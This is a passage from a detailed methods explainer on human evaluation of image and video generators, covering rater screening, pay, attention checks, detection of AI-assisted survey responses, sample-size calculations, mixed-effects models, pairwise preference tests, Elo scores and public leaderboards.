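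The table has no confidence intervals, and the groups may have been small. Each worker could score at most 40 pictures, so 600 ratings required at least 15 people, but perhaps not many more. The differences between the second and third groups are therefore hard to interpret. The test raised alpha for alignment from 0.26 to 0.40, as one might expect from a test of English and of matching pictures to text, but it did not raise alpha for fidelity.

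Stricter filters also shrink the pool of workers. The test made ratings slower to collect but the Masters filter did not, so Otani and colleagues used Masters in their main study, though they noted that Amazon's criteria for the status were unclear. Nobody can use the filter now, since Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Teams on other sites can still write their own test, as the makers of HYPE did.

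### Pay, attention checks and limits per worker

Otani and colleagues paid $0.04 per task in these trials. At the median speeds in the table, the fastest group earned $12 an hour and the Masters, who took about twice as long, earned $5.76, so paying per task rewards haste. The timings are approximate because they measure the interval between submissions and some workers use software to accept tasks automatically.

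For the main study, Otani and colleagues raised the rate to $0.05 per task, or $10 an hour at the median time of 18 seconds. A fairer method is to time a careful rater first and set the rate from that. If the rater takes 25 seconds per task, $10 an hour is about 7 cents each. It is unclear from this experiment whether better pay would also produce better ratings, since all four groups had the same rate.

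Attention checks are items that only an inattentive person should get wrong. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) used one in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, a study of 1,056 short stories, most of them machine-written. Workers had to type the name of the first character mentioned in the story. The researchers also rejected any judgment made in under 30 seconds, accepted only Masters in the same five English-speaking countries, and paid $0.28 per story for an expected 90 to 120 seconds of work.

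Attention checks can show that a rater opened the story, but they don't ensure that raters agree. Even with all these precautions, the intraclass correlation for the average of three raters was only 0.28 for how surprising the ending was and 0.56 for how complex the story was. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rater's reliability was about 0.12 for surprise and 0.30 for complexity.

For images, the equivalent check is a picture whose correct rating is obvious, such as a photograph of a dog captioned "a red bicycle". The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out that real people sometimes fail such checks too, so one failure is weak grounds for rejecting a rater. Researchers should choose the rule for rejecting raters before they see the scores.

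Otani and colleagues also suggest filtering out raters afterwards if they agree poorly with the rest. This will raise alpha whether or not the removed raters were careless. The filter is defensible when raters count cats, but when they judge aesthetic quality it could remove everyone with minority taste.

Limiting the number of tasks per worker prevents a few people from supplying most of the ratings. In the study by Chhun and colleagues, three people supplied 2,490 of the 3,168 sets of ratings, or about 79%, so the averages mostly reflect their opinions. Otani and colleagues limited each worker to 250 tasks in their main study, so no one could supply more than 1.7% of the 15,000 ratings.

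### Colleagues, paid crowds and experts

Many research teams use colleagues or students as raters instead of paid crowds. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, tested whether such people give the same answers as Mechanical Turk Masters. The raters chose the better of two generated videos on each of six criteria. The protocol, T2VHE, includes training in which raters read a definition of each criterion, two or three aspects to consider, and a worked example of each aspect.

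Zhang and colleagues compared untrained laboratory raters, trained laboratory raters and Masters on 200 pairs of videos, with five people judging each pair in every group. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the Masters alone, and then for mixtures of Masters and laboratory raters:

| Criterion | Masters alone | Masters with untrained laboratory raters | Masters with trained laboratory raters |
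| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video quality | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Steadiness over time | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Motion | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Ethics | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Overall preference | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

After training, the laboratory raters ranked the five video generators in the same order as the Masters, which the untrained raters had not done. The trained raters also agreed more with one another, with alpha for video quality rising from 0.22 to 0.34.

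The Masters had received the same training, so the experiment compared trained people with untrained people and can't establish that crowd workers as such are better than untrained colleagues. It shows that shared instructions lead two different groups to similar answers, but those answers aren't necessarily more valid, since one criterion that the raters learned, video quality, mixed realism with beauty.

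Training also can't stop colleagues from recognising their own group's model by its style, even with model names hidden, if they have already seen hundreds of its images.

Experts are useful when judging a picture requires knowledge that most people lack. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, generated safety-training pictures of accidents from official injury reports. Three construction professionals and three civil engineering students judged them. The single images looked convincing (average fidelity 4.14 out of 5), but the reviewers found that only 62% showed the hazard in the report correctly. They also noticed a work zone laid out illogically and a welding tool plugged into the head of an excavator, both of which an ordinary rater would probably have missed.

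The experts did not agree closely, however. Two experts rating the same image differed on average by 0.84 points for fidelity and 0.89 for alignment. Two fidelity scores picked at random from the whole set would differ by roughly 1.1, so experts' scores for the same image were only a little closer than random pairs.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.34 for whether a single image showed the right hazard and below 0.23 for whether the scene was realistic. The experts seem to have had different ideas of a realistic work zone. A high pass rate can lower kappa, and 79% of the single images passed on realism, but kappa was also below 0.23 for the picture sequences, of which only 55% passed. Neece and colleagues suggest splitting the realism criterion into more specific questions.

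The reviewers with the most time can also easily dominate a small expert panel. Two of the six reviewers did about 84% of the evaluations, so the published averages largely reflect their views, and the study can't reliably compare the professionals with the students.

A screened crowd is usually the best choice for rating fidelity, since the images have to look convincing to ordinary viewers. Trained colleagues may rate prompt alignment as well as a crowd does if the researchers hide which model made each image. Specialised content calls for experts, but they can answer a narrow question ("Is this the accident in the report?") while a crowd rates realism.

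### Language and culture

In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, the location filter raised alpha for fidelity from 0.11 to 0.39. Raters' backgrounds may not explain the whole increase, because the filter changes several things at once. It selects for fluent English, familiarity with scenes from English-speaking countries, and perhaps a different mix of careful and careless workers. It is also unreliable, since workers can disguise their location and many residents of the United States don't speak English as their main language.

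Judging fidelity requires little English, so carelessness probably explains much of the improvement on that criterion. Culture may matter more for alignment and aesthetic quality. Raters in Osaka and Glasgow may disagree about whether a picture of rice, grilled fish and soup is a good match for the prompt "a family breakfast", because typical breakfasts differ between the two cities.

Filtering by location hides this kind of disagreement. The scores then represent English-speaking online workers, even if the generator has users everywhere. To measure the effect of culture, a team would have to recruit perhaps 50 people in each of several countries, give them the same images with carefully translated prompts, and check whether ratings differ more between countries than within them. It should also check whether the differences are concentrated in certain prompts. If the Osaka raters score every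 image half a point lower, they may simply use the scale differently. If they score only the breakfasts lower, culture is a more likely explanation.

### AI in the crowd

Paid raters can now ask a chatbot what score to give, or have an AI agent do the whole task in a web browser. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers have measured different things.

To detect chatbot use, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every written answer, or admitted using AI. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site aimed at researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

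Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents that complete surveys by themselves. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, they flagged 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. Most of the flagged responses seemed to come from old-fashioned scripts. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of AI.

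Prolific paid for that study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and an agent designed to avoid detection might evade it. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector.

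Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates. The share of participants who failed the study's tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven online platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. If people online also failed 2.4% of the time and the tests caught every agent, AI agents would make up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst. These shares could be too high, because bored people at home may well fail more often than people in a laboratory.

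*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often online research participants use AI. Weekly ChatGPT users on a research platform donated their chat histories, which the study matched with 712,930 submissions. About 68% of these workers had used AI on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. This estimate may be too low because people who hide their AI use are less likely to donate their histories, and the histories don't show help from other chatbots. It may also be too high for workers in general, since people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it for paid tasks more than others do.

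Guntuku also found that half of the assisted submissions involved questions with a fixed set of answers, which the platform's detector for written responses does not cover. An image rating study that consists only of clicks is therefore not safe from chatbots. In addition, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of assisted submissions, so limiting the number of tasks per worker also limits the damage that a heavy AI user can do.

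Agreement between raters won't reveal the problem. Raters who ask the same chatbot for a score will tend to get similar answers, which would raise alpha and could make the study look more reliable.

Researchers have tested several countermeasures:

- Asking people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people out of 50 to none. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.
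- Blocking copy and paste. On Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29% of the responses were low-quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. This wouldn't help with images anyway, since a rater can show the chatbot a screenshot.
- Rejecting fast responses. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users had a longer median time than the others, about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant.
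- Setting traps for agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agent set-ups 40 times each through a survey with many hidden checks. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. A box that only software should see caught one agent every time and another only 3% of the time.
- Asking for written answers. In the same experiment, written answers separated agents from people far better than timing or answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Detection software is less useful here. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors fell towards chance when agents imitated a whole person, but that combining several clues from the agents' behaviour worked better.

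The results for scale answers are a problem for rating studies, which collect scores from 1 to 5. A team could ask raters to describe the worst fault in every tenth image, which costs little and gives the team some text to examine. Rilla and colleagues also found that cost is no longer much of a barrier, because three of the set-ups ran on a desktop computer for the price of the electricity.

Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers researchers double their money back for AI submissions, but only for those that Prolific's own check flags, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that passes the check. The Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents usually improves the data but that no single method solves the problem.

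### One hundred prompts or five hundred

Otani and colleagues examined how many prompts and how many ratings per image a study needs by resampling ratings they had already collected.

To test how many prompts are needed, they took the results for 1,000 COCO captions, drew a random subset of the captions, and calculated each model's average score on it. They repeated this 500 times and plotted the range containing the middle 90% of each model's averages. With small subsets, the ranges for different models overlapped heavily, so a different choice of prompts could have reversed the ranking.

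Otani and colleagues give two figures for how many prompts are enough. When they describe the experiment, they say that consistent conclusions about these four models need more than 100 prompts. In their review of earlier studies, they cite the same experiment as evidence that a stable ranking needs more than 500. They don't explain the difference, but their published scores suggest a reason.

The number of prompts needed depends on the gap between the models. If image scores have a standard deviation of s, the 90% ranges of two models stop overlapping at roughly

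n = (3.29 × s ÷ gap)²

On fidelity, the two closest generators were GLIDE and CogView2, with a gap of 0.37 and s of about 0.95, so telling them apart takes about 70 prompts. On alignment, LAFITE and CogView2 were only 0.18 apart and s was about 1, which raises the number to about 330. A set of 100 prompts would therefore be enough for the fidelity ranking, but the full alignment ranking needs several hundred. On this reading, "more than 100" refers to most of the comparisons and "more than 500" is a cautious figure for the closest one. The 500 could also be a mistake, since it is the number of times the resampling was repeated.

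Neither figure is a general rule, because halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of prompts needed. Models 0.1 points apart would need more than 1,000. The calculation somewhat overestimates these numbers because it compares a separate range for each model. If both models use the same prompts, researchers can analyse the difference on each prompt, which reduces the noise from prompts that are hard for both models.

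To test how many ratings are needed, Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 pictures, a real photograph and a Stable Diffusion image for each of 13 captions. They repeatedly drew random samples of these ratings and compared the average scores of the generated images and the photographs. With few ratings per picture, the generated images sometimes scored higher on alignment, but with more ratings the photographs did. They suggest treating only a gap of more than 0.5 as conclusive when the budget is small.

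This experiment probably exaggerates the noise in a typical study, because Otani and colleagues chose captions on which three raters had disagreed in a trial. The ratings of some pictures had several peaks, which suggests that raters fell into groups with different opinions rather than varying around a single one.

### Dividing a fixed number of ratings

A team that can afford 300 ratings per model must decide whether to use many prompts with few ratings each or few prompts with many. With one image per prompt, n prompts and r ratings of each image, the standard error of the model's mean opinion score is

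SE = √(prompt variance ÷ n + rating variance ÷ (n × r))

The prompt variance measures how much the true quality of the model's images varies between prompts. The rating variance measures how much individual ratings of an image vary around its true score. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

If the standard deviation is 0.8 between prompts and 0.9 between ratings of the same image, the variances are 0.64 and 0.81. They add up to 1.45, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 for all the ratings. This is within the range of 1.05 to 1.35 that Neece and colleagues found with their experts.

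| Prompts | Ratings per image | Total ratings | Standard error | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.124 | ±0.24 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.095 | ±0.19 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.070 | ±0.14 |

Using more prompts always gives a smaller margin here, because the second part of the formula depends only on the total number of ratings, which is 300 in every row. Extra ratings of the same images reduce only that part. With 50 prompts, even an infinite number of raters would shrink the margin only from 0.24 to 0.22.

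The invented study of Models A and B had four prompts and five raters. With the same variances, its margin of error would be about ±0.9 for each model, so Model A's lead of 0.4 is very little evidence that it is better.

A common mistake is to ignore the prompts and base the margin on the standard deviation of all the ratings divided by the square root of 300. This gives 0.14 for every row of the table. For the study with 50 prompts, 0.14 is little more than half the correct margin, because the calculation treats six ratings of one picture as ratings of six different pictures.

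However, researchers can't check agreement between raters with only one rating per image. If an image gets a 1, they can't tell whether the image was bad or the rater was careless. They also can't estimate the two variances in the formula separately.

A good compromise is to collect one rating for most images and several for a few. With 240 images rated once and 20 rated three times, the team still uses 300 ratings, and the margin rises only from 0.136 to 0.144. Twenty images give only a rough estimate of alpha. A team that wants a stable alpha will need more raters on those images, and some methods in the 2026 experiment on matching methods to skills needed four or more.

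### When a few people give most of the ratings

The formula leaves out differences between raters. It is correct only if each rating comes from a different person, because it assumes that a rater's severity on one image is unrelated to their severity on the next. In practice, a strict rater who scores 100 images lowers the scores of all 100.

Otani and colleagues checked their data for workers who rated consistently high or low. Some workers' average scores were far above or below the rest, but those workers might have happened to see unusually good or bad pictures. When the researchers adjusted each rating by the average for its picture, the workers looked more alike, though a few were still biased. The adjustment also hid about a third of any real leniency, because each picture had only three ratings and the average included the worker's own.

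To allow for strictness, we can split the rating variance into a part due to the rater's general severity and a remainder, and add severity variance ÷ number of raters. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 0.4. Its variance is 0.16, which leaves 0.65 of the 0.81 for other scatter. Here are the margins for 300 images with one rating each:

| Raters | Images per rater | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
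| 3 | 100 | ±0.47 |
| 30 | 10 | ±0.19 |
| 300 | 1 | ±0.14 |

For the same number of ratings, the margin with three raters is more than three times the margin with 300. This is the statistical reason to limit the number of tasks per worker.

Differences in how harshly raters score cancel out when comparing two models if every rater scores equal numbers of images from both. But raters may also differ in which model they prefer. Suppose raters score Model A 0.3 points above Model B on average, and this gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4. With five raters, that variation alone gives the estimated difference a margin of error of about ±0.35, and having them rate more images would not reduce it.

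### Mixed-effects models and two-way resampling

A mixed-effects model estimates all these sources of variation together. For a rating study, a typical version is

score = model's average + prompt + rater + (prompt × model) + (rater × model) + leftover

The model's average is a fixed effect, meaning the researchers want to know its value for these particular generators. The other terms are random effects. The researchers treat the prompts and raters as samples from larger populations, and the software estimates how much those populations vary. The prompt × model term allows one generator to be better at cats and another at street scenes, while the rater × model term allows different raters to prefer different generators.

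The method doesn't require every rater to score every item, because the software compares each rater with others who scored the same items, as the bias correction for speech ratings does. A rater who gave only three scores, all of them 1, will get an estimated severity between the one those scores suggest and the average rater's, since three ratings are weak evidence.

The raters' work must overlap, however, because if one group rates only Model A's images and another rates only Model B's, no analysis can separate a better model from a more generous group. With only five raters, the software has just five examples from which to estimate how much people vary, so its confidence intervals may be too narrow. Researchers who don't want to treat the scores as evenly spaced can add the same random effects to an ordered-probit model.

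A bootstrap is an alternative that requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. To allow for both prompts and raters, the researchers resample both:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study had, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Draw as many raters as the study had, in the same way.
3. Keep the ratings that the drawn raters gave to images from the drawn prompts. If a rater or prompt was drawn twice, count its ratings twice.
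4. Calculate the difference between the two models' average scores.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling only the prompts, as in the first experiment by Otani and colleagues, shows how results could vary with other prompts and the same raters. Resampling only the raters, as HYPE did with its 30 per run, shows how they could vary with other raters and the same images. Judging whether another team would reach the same conclusion requires resampling both prompts and raters. This tends to give intervals that are somewhat too wide, because it counts the residual variance more than once, so a difference that is still clear with these wider intervals is fairly reliable.

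## Pairwise preference tests and public voting

In a pairwise preference test, raters see two images made from the same prompt and choose the better one. Differences in how strict raters are matter less than in absolute rating, because someone who thinks all generated images are poor still has to pick one of the two. For example, a team comparing Models A and B could show raters a bicycle image from each model side by side and ask, "Which looks more like a real photograph?"

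The software should randomize which model's image appears on the left. Suppose the two models are equally good, but a fifth of the raters always click the left image without looking. If Model A's image is always on the left, A will win 60% of the choices. If the sides are randomized, the careless clicks divide evenly and A wins about 50%.

Some tests offer a third answer, such as "no difference". Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, generally recommend leaving it out. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which each "no difference" answer counted as half a vote for each side, and the estimated gaps came out too small. This happens because people who see little difference often still lean one way. Suppose 62 of 100 raters choose A, 8 choose B and 30 choose "no difference". Splitting the 30 evenly gives A 77%. If those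 30 had had to choose, perhaps 20 would have picked A, raising its share to 82%.

Without a tie option, a 50% result could mean that nobody sees a difference or that half the raters strongly prefer one image and half the other.

### Win rates, Bradley–Terry and Elo

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Raw win rates can mislead when there are more than two models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the T2VHE protocol for comparing video generators, point out that a model often compared with strong models may have a lower win rate than one compared with weak models.

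The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for this by giving each image generator a strength. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A beats B) = a ÷ (a + b)

So if raters choose A over B 82% of the time, A is 82 ÷ 18 = 4.56 times as strong as B. Elo scores, which come from chess, express this ratio as a difference in points:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

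For an 82% win rate, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.82 ÷ 0.18), or about 263 points.

| Win rate | Elo gap |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 82% | 263 |
| 91% | 402 |
| 99% | 798 |

Because rating gaps add up, researchers can predict results for pairs of models that raters have never compared. If A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should be about 334 points ahead of C and beat it 87% of the time. The prediction fails if preferences are circular. Raters might prefer A to B for its lighting, B to C for its faces and C to A for its colours, and a single score for each model cannot represent that.

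With many models, software finds the strengths by repeated calculation. It gives every model the same strength, then replaces each model's strength with

new strength = Σ(wins × rival's strength ÷ combined strength) ÷ Σ(losses ÷ combined strength)

The sums run over all the model's rivals, and "combined strength" is the model's strength plus the rival's. The software repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing. With only A and B, and B's strength held at 1, the formula gives A a strength of 82 ÷ 18 = 4.56 in one step. Rapidata, a company that collects judgments through mobile apps, used this method in a study with two million votes. The formula in *Finding the subjective truth*, Rapidata's post about that study, has losses in both sums, which is probably a misprint because it would ignore a model's wins.

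The original Elo method adjusts the scores after every vote, which suits a website where votes keep arriving. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If the largest possible change is 32 points, a model that should win 82% of the time gains 5.8 points for a win and loses 26.2 for a loss, so its score stays the same on average if it does win 82% of the time. The order of the votes affects the scores, so a site can also fit a Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once and report the result in Elo points.

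Image researchers often use an older model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that a rater's impression of each image follows a bell curve centered on the image's true quality, much as the ordered-probit model does for ratings. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk scale quality so that a difference of 1 means a 75% win rate and a difference of 2 means 91%. On this scale, an 82% win rate means a difference of 1.36. They consider the choice between the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models a matter of preference.

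Zhang and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. It multiplies the rival's strength by a tolerance θ, so if models A and B have strengths a and b, A wins with probability a ÷ (a + θb) and B wins with probability b ÷ (b + θa). The remaining probability goes to ties. If the models are equally strong and θ is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and 20% of the comparisons are ties.

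### How many choices a test needs

The 95% margin of error for a win rate w from n independent choices is 1.96 × √(w(1 − w) ÷ n). If A wins 82 of 100 choices, the margin is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true win rate is probably between 74.5% and 89.5%. That range corresponds to an Elo lead of 186 to 372 points.

A small lead takes many more choices to detect than a large one. At the 5% significance level, a team needs about 780 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. It needs about 190 for a win rate of 60% and about 4,900 for one of 52%.

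These figures assume that every choice is independent, so, as with ratings, a team should spread its choices over many prompts and many raters.

Lopsided results also make the scores less reliable. If all ten raters choose A over B, the best-fitting strength for A is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that discarding unanimous results makes the gaps between scores too small, while keeping them makes the gaps too large. They reduce the error by assuming that most differences are moderate. Even so, they consider the scores especially unreliable when one condition wins more than 91% of its comparisons with another, so the test works best with models that are fairly close in strength.

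### Whether choosing is more reliable than rating

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk argue that choosing between two images is simpler for raters than scoring them, usually more sensitive, and sometimes faster. It also avoids the need to keep a scale consistent. They give the example of LIVE, a well-known collection of damaged images whose raters judged each type of damage in a separate session. The resulting scales did not match, and the researchers had to run eight more experiments to align them. Mohammadi and Ascenso (2024) add in *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* that rating scales are insensitive to small differences, and that comparison is becoming popular for judging compressed images that look almost identical to the original.

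Most of this experience comes from comparing damaged copies of a single original image. Two generated images of "a fish stall in the rain" may differ in composition, style and the number of fish, so choosing the better one is harder.

The most direct comparison of the two methods used animation. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, showed 100 people short videos of a figure that gestured as it spoke. For each of ten pairs, each person chose the more human-like video or "equal", and also rated both videos from 1 to 5.

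| | Choosing | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per pair | 25 | 31 |
| Intraclass correlation, average of 12 people | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Weighted kappa, single person | 0.23 | 0.14 |

These differences were statistically significant, but they are less impressive than they look. People could play both videos at once when choosing but not when rating, which may explain the six-second difference. Rating a pair also produced two scores, at about 15 seconds each. Comparing four models would take six choices, or 150 seconds, but only four ratings, or about 62 seconds.

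Part of the gap in agreement comes from how Wolfert and colleagues measured it. Their intraclass correlation counts a generous rater's higher scores as error, whereas generosity doesn't affect which of two videos a rater chooses. But if everyone rates both videos, a rater's generosity raises both scores and has little effect on the comparison between models.

Both methods also led to the same conclusions about the models. Wolfert and colleagues estimated how much more clearly the full system beat a bad rival than a fairly good one. The estimate was 0.66 for ratings (95% interval 0.40 to 0.92) and 1.07 for choices (95% interval 0.45 to 1.69). The two estimates are in different units, but the interval for ratings is narrower relative to its estimate. So although raters agreed less on their ratings, there is no sign that the ratings were worse at distinguishing the models.

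In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. When they chose the better of two image-caption pairs, they agreed 95% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.85. When they rated each pair from 1 to 5, the average correlation between two people was 0.65. But each task had only ten questions, and in at least eight of the ten choices, earlier raters had scored the two options about two points or more apart, so almost any method would have produced agreement on them.

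In Gecko, a comparison of annotation templates by Wiles and colleagues, raters agreed less when comparing images side by side than when judging one image at a time. In the side-by-side template, three raters chose the image that matched the prompt better or answered "Unsure". Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.45 on the existing prompts and 0.49 on the new ones, compared with averages between 0.58 and 0.76 for the three single-image templates.

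The results may conflict mainly because alpha measures something different for choices than for ratings. Suppose two generators both draw "a cat" perfectly and both fail to draw "a sign that says OPEN 24 HOURS". Raters will give both cats a 5 and both signs a 1, so alpha for the ratings will be 1.00. If they have to choose the better cat and the better sign, they can only guess, and alpha will be close to zero even though they are just as careful. Raters can easily agree on scores when some prompts are harder than others for every generator, but comparing two images of the same prompt removes that difference in difficulty. Alpha for ratings can therefore be high even when raters agree little about which generator is better.

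Agreement on choices should then be lower when the models are more similar, and a study of image grids supports this. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, compared systems A, B and B′, a smaller version of B. Raters imagined that two designers had each sketched eight pictures for a presentation, then rated their preference on a five-step scale from "X is much better" through "the same" to "Y is much better". Three people judged each pair of grids, for a total of 13,500 judgments.

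| Prompts | Fleiss's kappa, five steps | Fleiss's kappa, direction only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short photo captions | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Long photo descriptions | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Prompts from users of a demo | 0.33 | 0.41 |

On the users' prompts, all three raters agreed on the direction of preference for 52% of the pairs comparing system A with B or B′. For pairs comparing B with B′, they agreed on only 34%, and over a third of the judgments were "the same".

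However, closeness can't explain why raters agreed less on the users' prompts than on the short captions. When comparing A with B, they called only 12% of the grids "the same" for the users' prompts, compared with 26% for the short captions. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that the users' prompts depend more on mood and style, which people judge differently. These prompts also led to more "much better" answers, so the raters seem to have had strong but conflicting preferences.

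The tie option is a weaker explanation for the conflicting results, because Gecko and the gesture study both had one, and raters in the gesture study still agreed more in their choices than in their ratings. The option's wording may matter, since "Unsure" can mean that the images are equally good or that the rater doesn't understand the prompt.

Wiles and colleagues also checked how well each single-image template predicted raters' side-by-side choices on their reliable prompts. Across the 12 combinations of six generator pairs and two prompt sets, the 1-to-5 scale was the best predictor five times, the question list four times and word marking three times. The scale had the lowest agreement between raters, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a template better predicts overall preference.

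A fairer test of the two methods would give two groups of raters the same images and the same amount of time, with one group choosing between images and the other rating them. The better method would be the one whose winner more often matches that of a much larger panel. Until someone runs that test on generated images, it seems reasonable to use choices to compare two or three similar models and ratings to compare larger sets of models. Wolfert and colleagues give similar advice.

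### The cost of comparing every pair

With n models, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to compare for each prompt. Four models make 6 pairs, ten make 45, and 88 make 3,828. If raters score each image separately instead, the number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of models.

If researchers already know the rough order of the models, they can compare only models next to each other in that order. Ten models then need nine pairs instead of 45. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that, for the same number of choices, this was about as accurate as comparing every pair and gave more stable estimates.

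Zhang and colleagues' T2VHE finds the useful pairs as it goes along. Their test had five video generators and 200 prompts, which made 2,000 pairs. The procedure is:

1. Automatic measures score every video, and the pairs with the closest scores go first. Raters judge 200 of these pairs.
2. The software estimates each generator's strength from the answers with the Rao–Kupper model.
3. It then works in batches, skipping some pairs because of the gap between the generators' strengths and updating the strengths as answers arrive.
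4. It stops when the ranking has stayed the same for several batches.

Raters judged an average of 1,068 pairs, or 53%, and the ranking was the same as in the full test. About three-quarters of the skipped comparisons involved Gen2, which was far ahead of the others. This made its score less precise, but even the low end of its confidence interval was above every other generator's score.

The saving of about half depends on having such a clear leader. With five nearly equal generators, the software could skip few pairs, and the ranking would keep changing. The stopping rule can also end the study too early, because a ranking can stay the same for several batches by chance.

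Mohammadi and Ascenso use a neural network to replace some of the human votes. The network estimates the quality of both images and how uncertain that quality is, which gives a probability that people would prefer the first. The researchers run it several times on each pair, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the predictions vary widely, people judge the pair. Otherwise, the researchers use the prediction. This lets them choose all the pairs before the test starts, so a malicious rater can't influence which pairs come next. But any bias in the network directly biases the results, and a network trained on compressed photographs may miss flaws in generated images, such as extra fingers.

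Pairwise comparisons can't establish whether the winning generator is any good, however many of them researchers collect. Wolfert and colleagues give the example of a poor system that beats a very poor one by a large margin. Elo scores have the same limitation because they have no fixed zero, so adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged. One remedy is to include real photographs in the comparisons. If raters choose a generator's images over photographs 45% of the time, the generator is good, at least at realism, regardless of how the other generators perform.

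### Public leaderboards

Public leaderboards use pairwise votes to compare image generators that people can already use. Visitors to a website see two images from unnamed models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into Elo-type scores. Nobody recruits a balanced panel or checks that each voter sees every model, so the results are closer to observational data than to those of an experiment.

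The best-known public voting site is Arena, formerly LMArena, where visitors type their own prompts. On 29 November 2026, the art category of its text-to-image board had 953,510 votes on 88 models. Arena (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first with 1,422 points and its GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst second with 1,418. OpenAI had five of the top six places, and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 was fourth.

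A four-point Elo lead means an expected win rate of 50.6%. It would take about 59,000 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a tie, so the models in first and second place are effectively equal.

Arena also lists the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, as having "86% of the frontier score". This percentage means very little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would raise it to 92% without any change in the models. The gap of roughly 200 points is more informative, since it implies that voters would choose the open model over the leader about 24% of the time.

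In January 2026, LMArena's board for all categories, *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026), gave more information about uncertainty. It had 4,179,342 votes on 38 models, and showed a margin of error for each score and a "rank spread", the range of places that a model might really occupy. The model in eighth place could have been anywhere from fifth to eleventh. Vote counts varied widely between models, with 36,258 for the leader and 702,921 for the Google model in fifth place. This does not bias a Bradley–Terry score in the way that it can bias a raw win rate, but newer models have wider margins of error.

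The other main board belongs to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In a version of its *Text to Image Leaderboard* that includes releases from September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst ranked first among 165 models with 1,195 points, six ahead of its sister model Flare. The margin of error for both was 9 points. The company fixes one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000 points and scores the rest relative to it. The lowest score was 455, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the generators in Gecko. The gap implies that Sunburst would beat it nearly 99% of the time.

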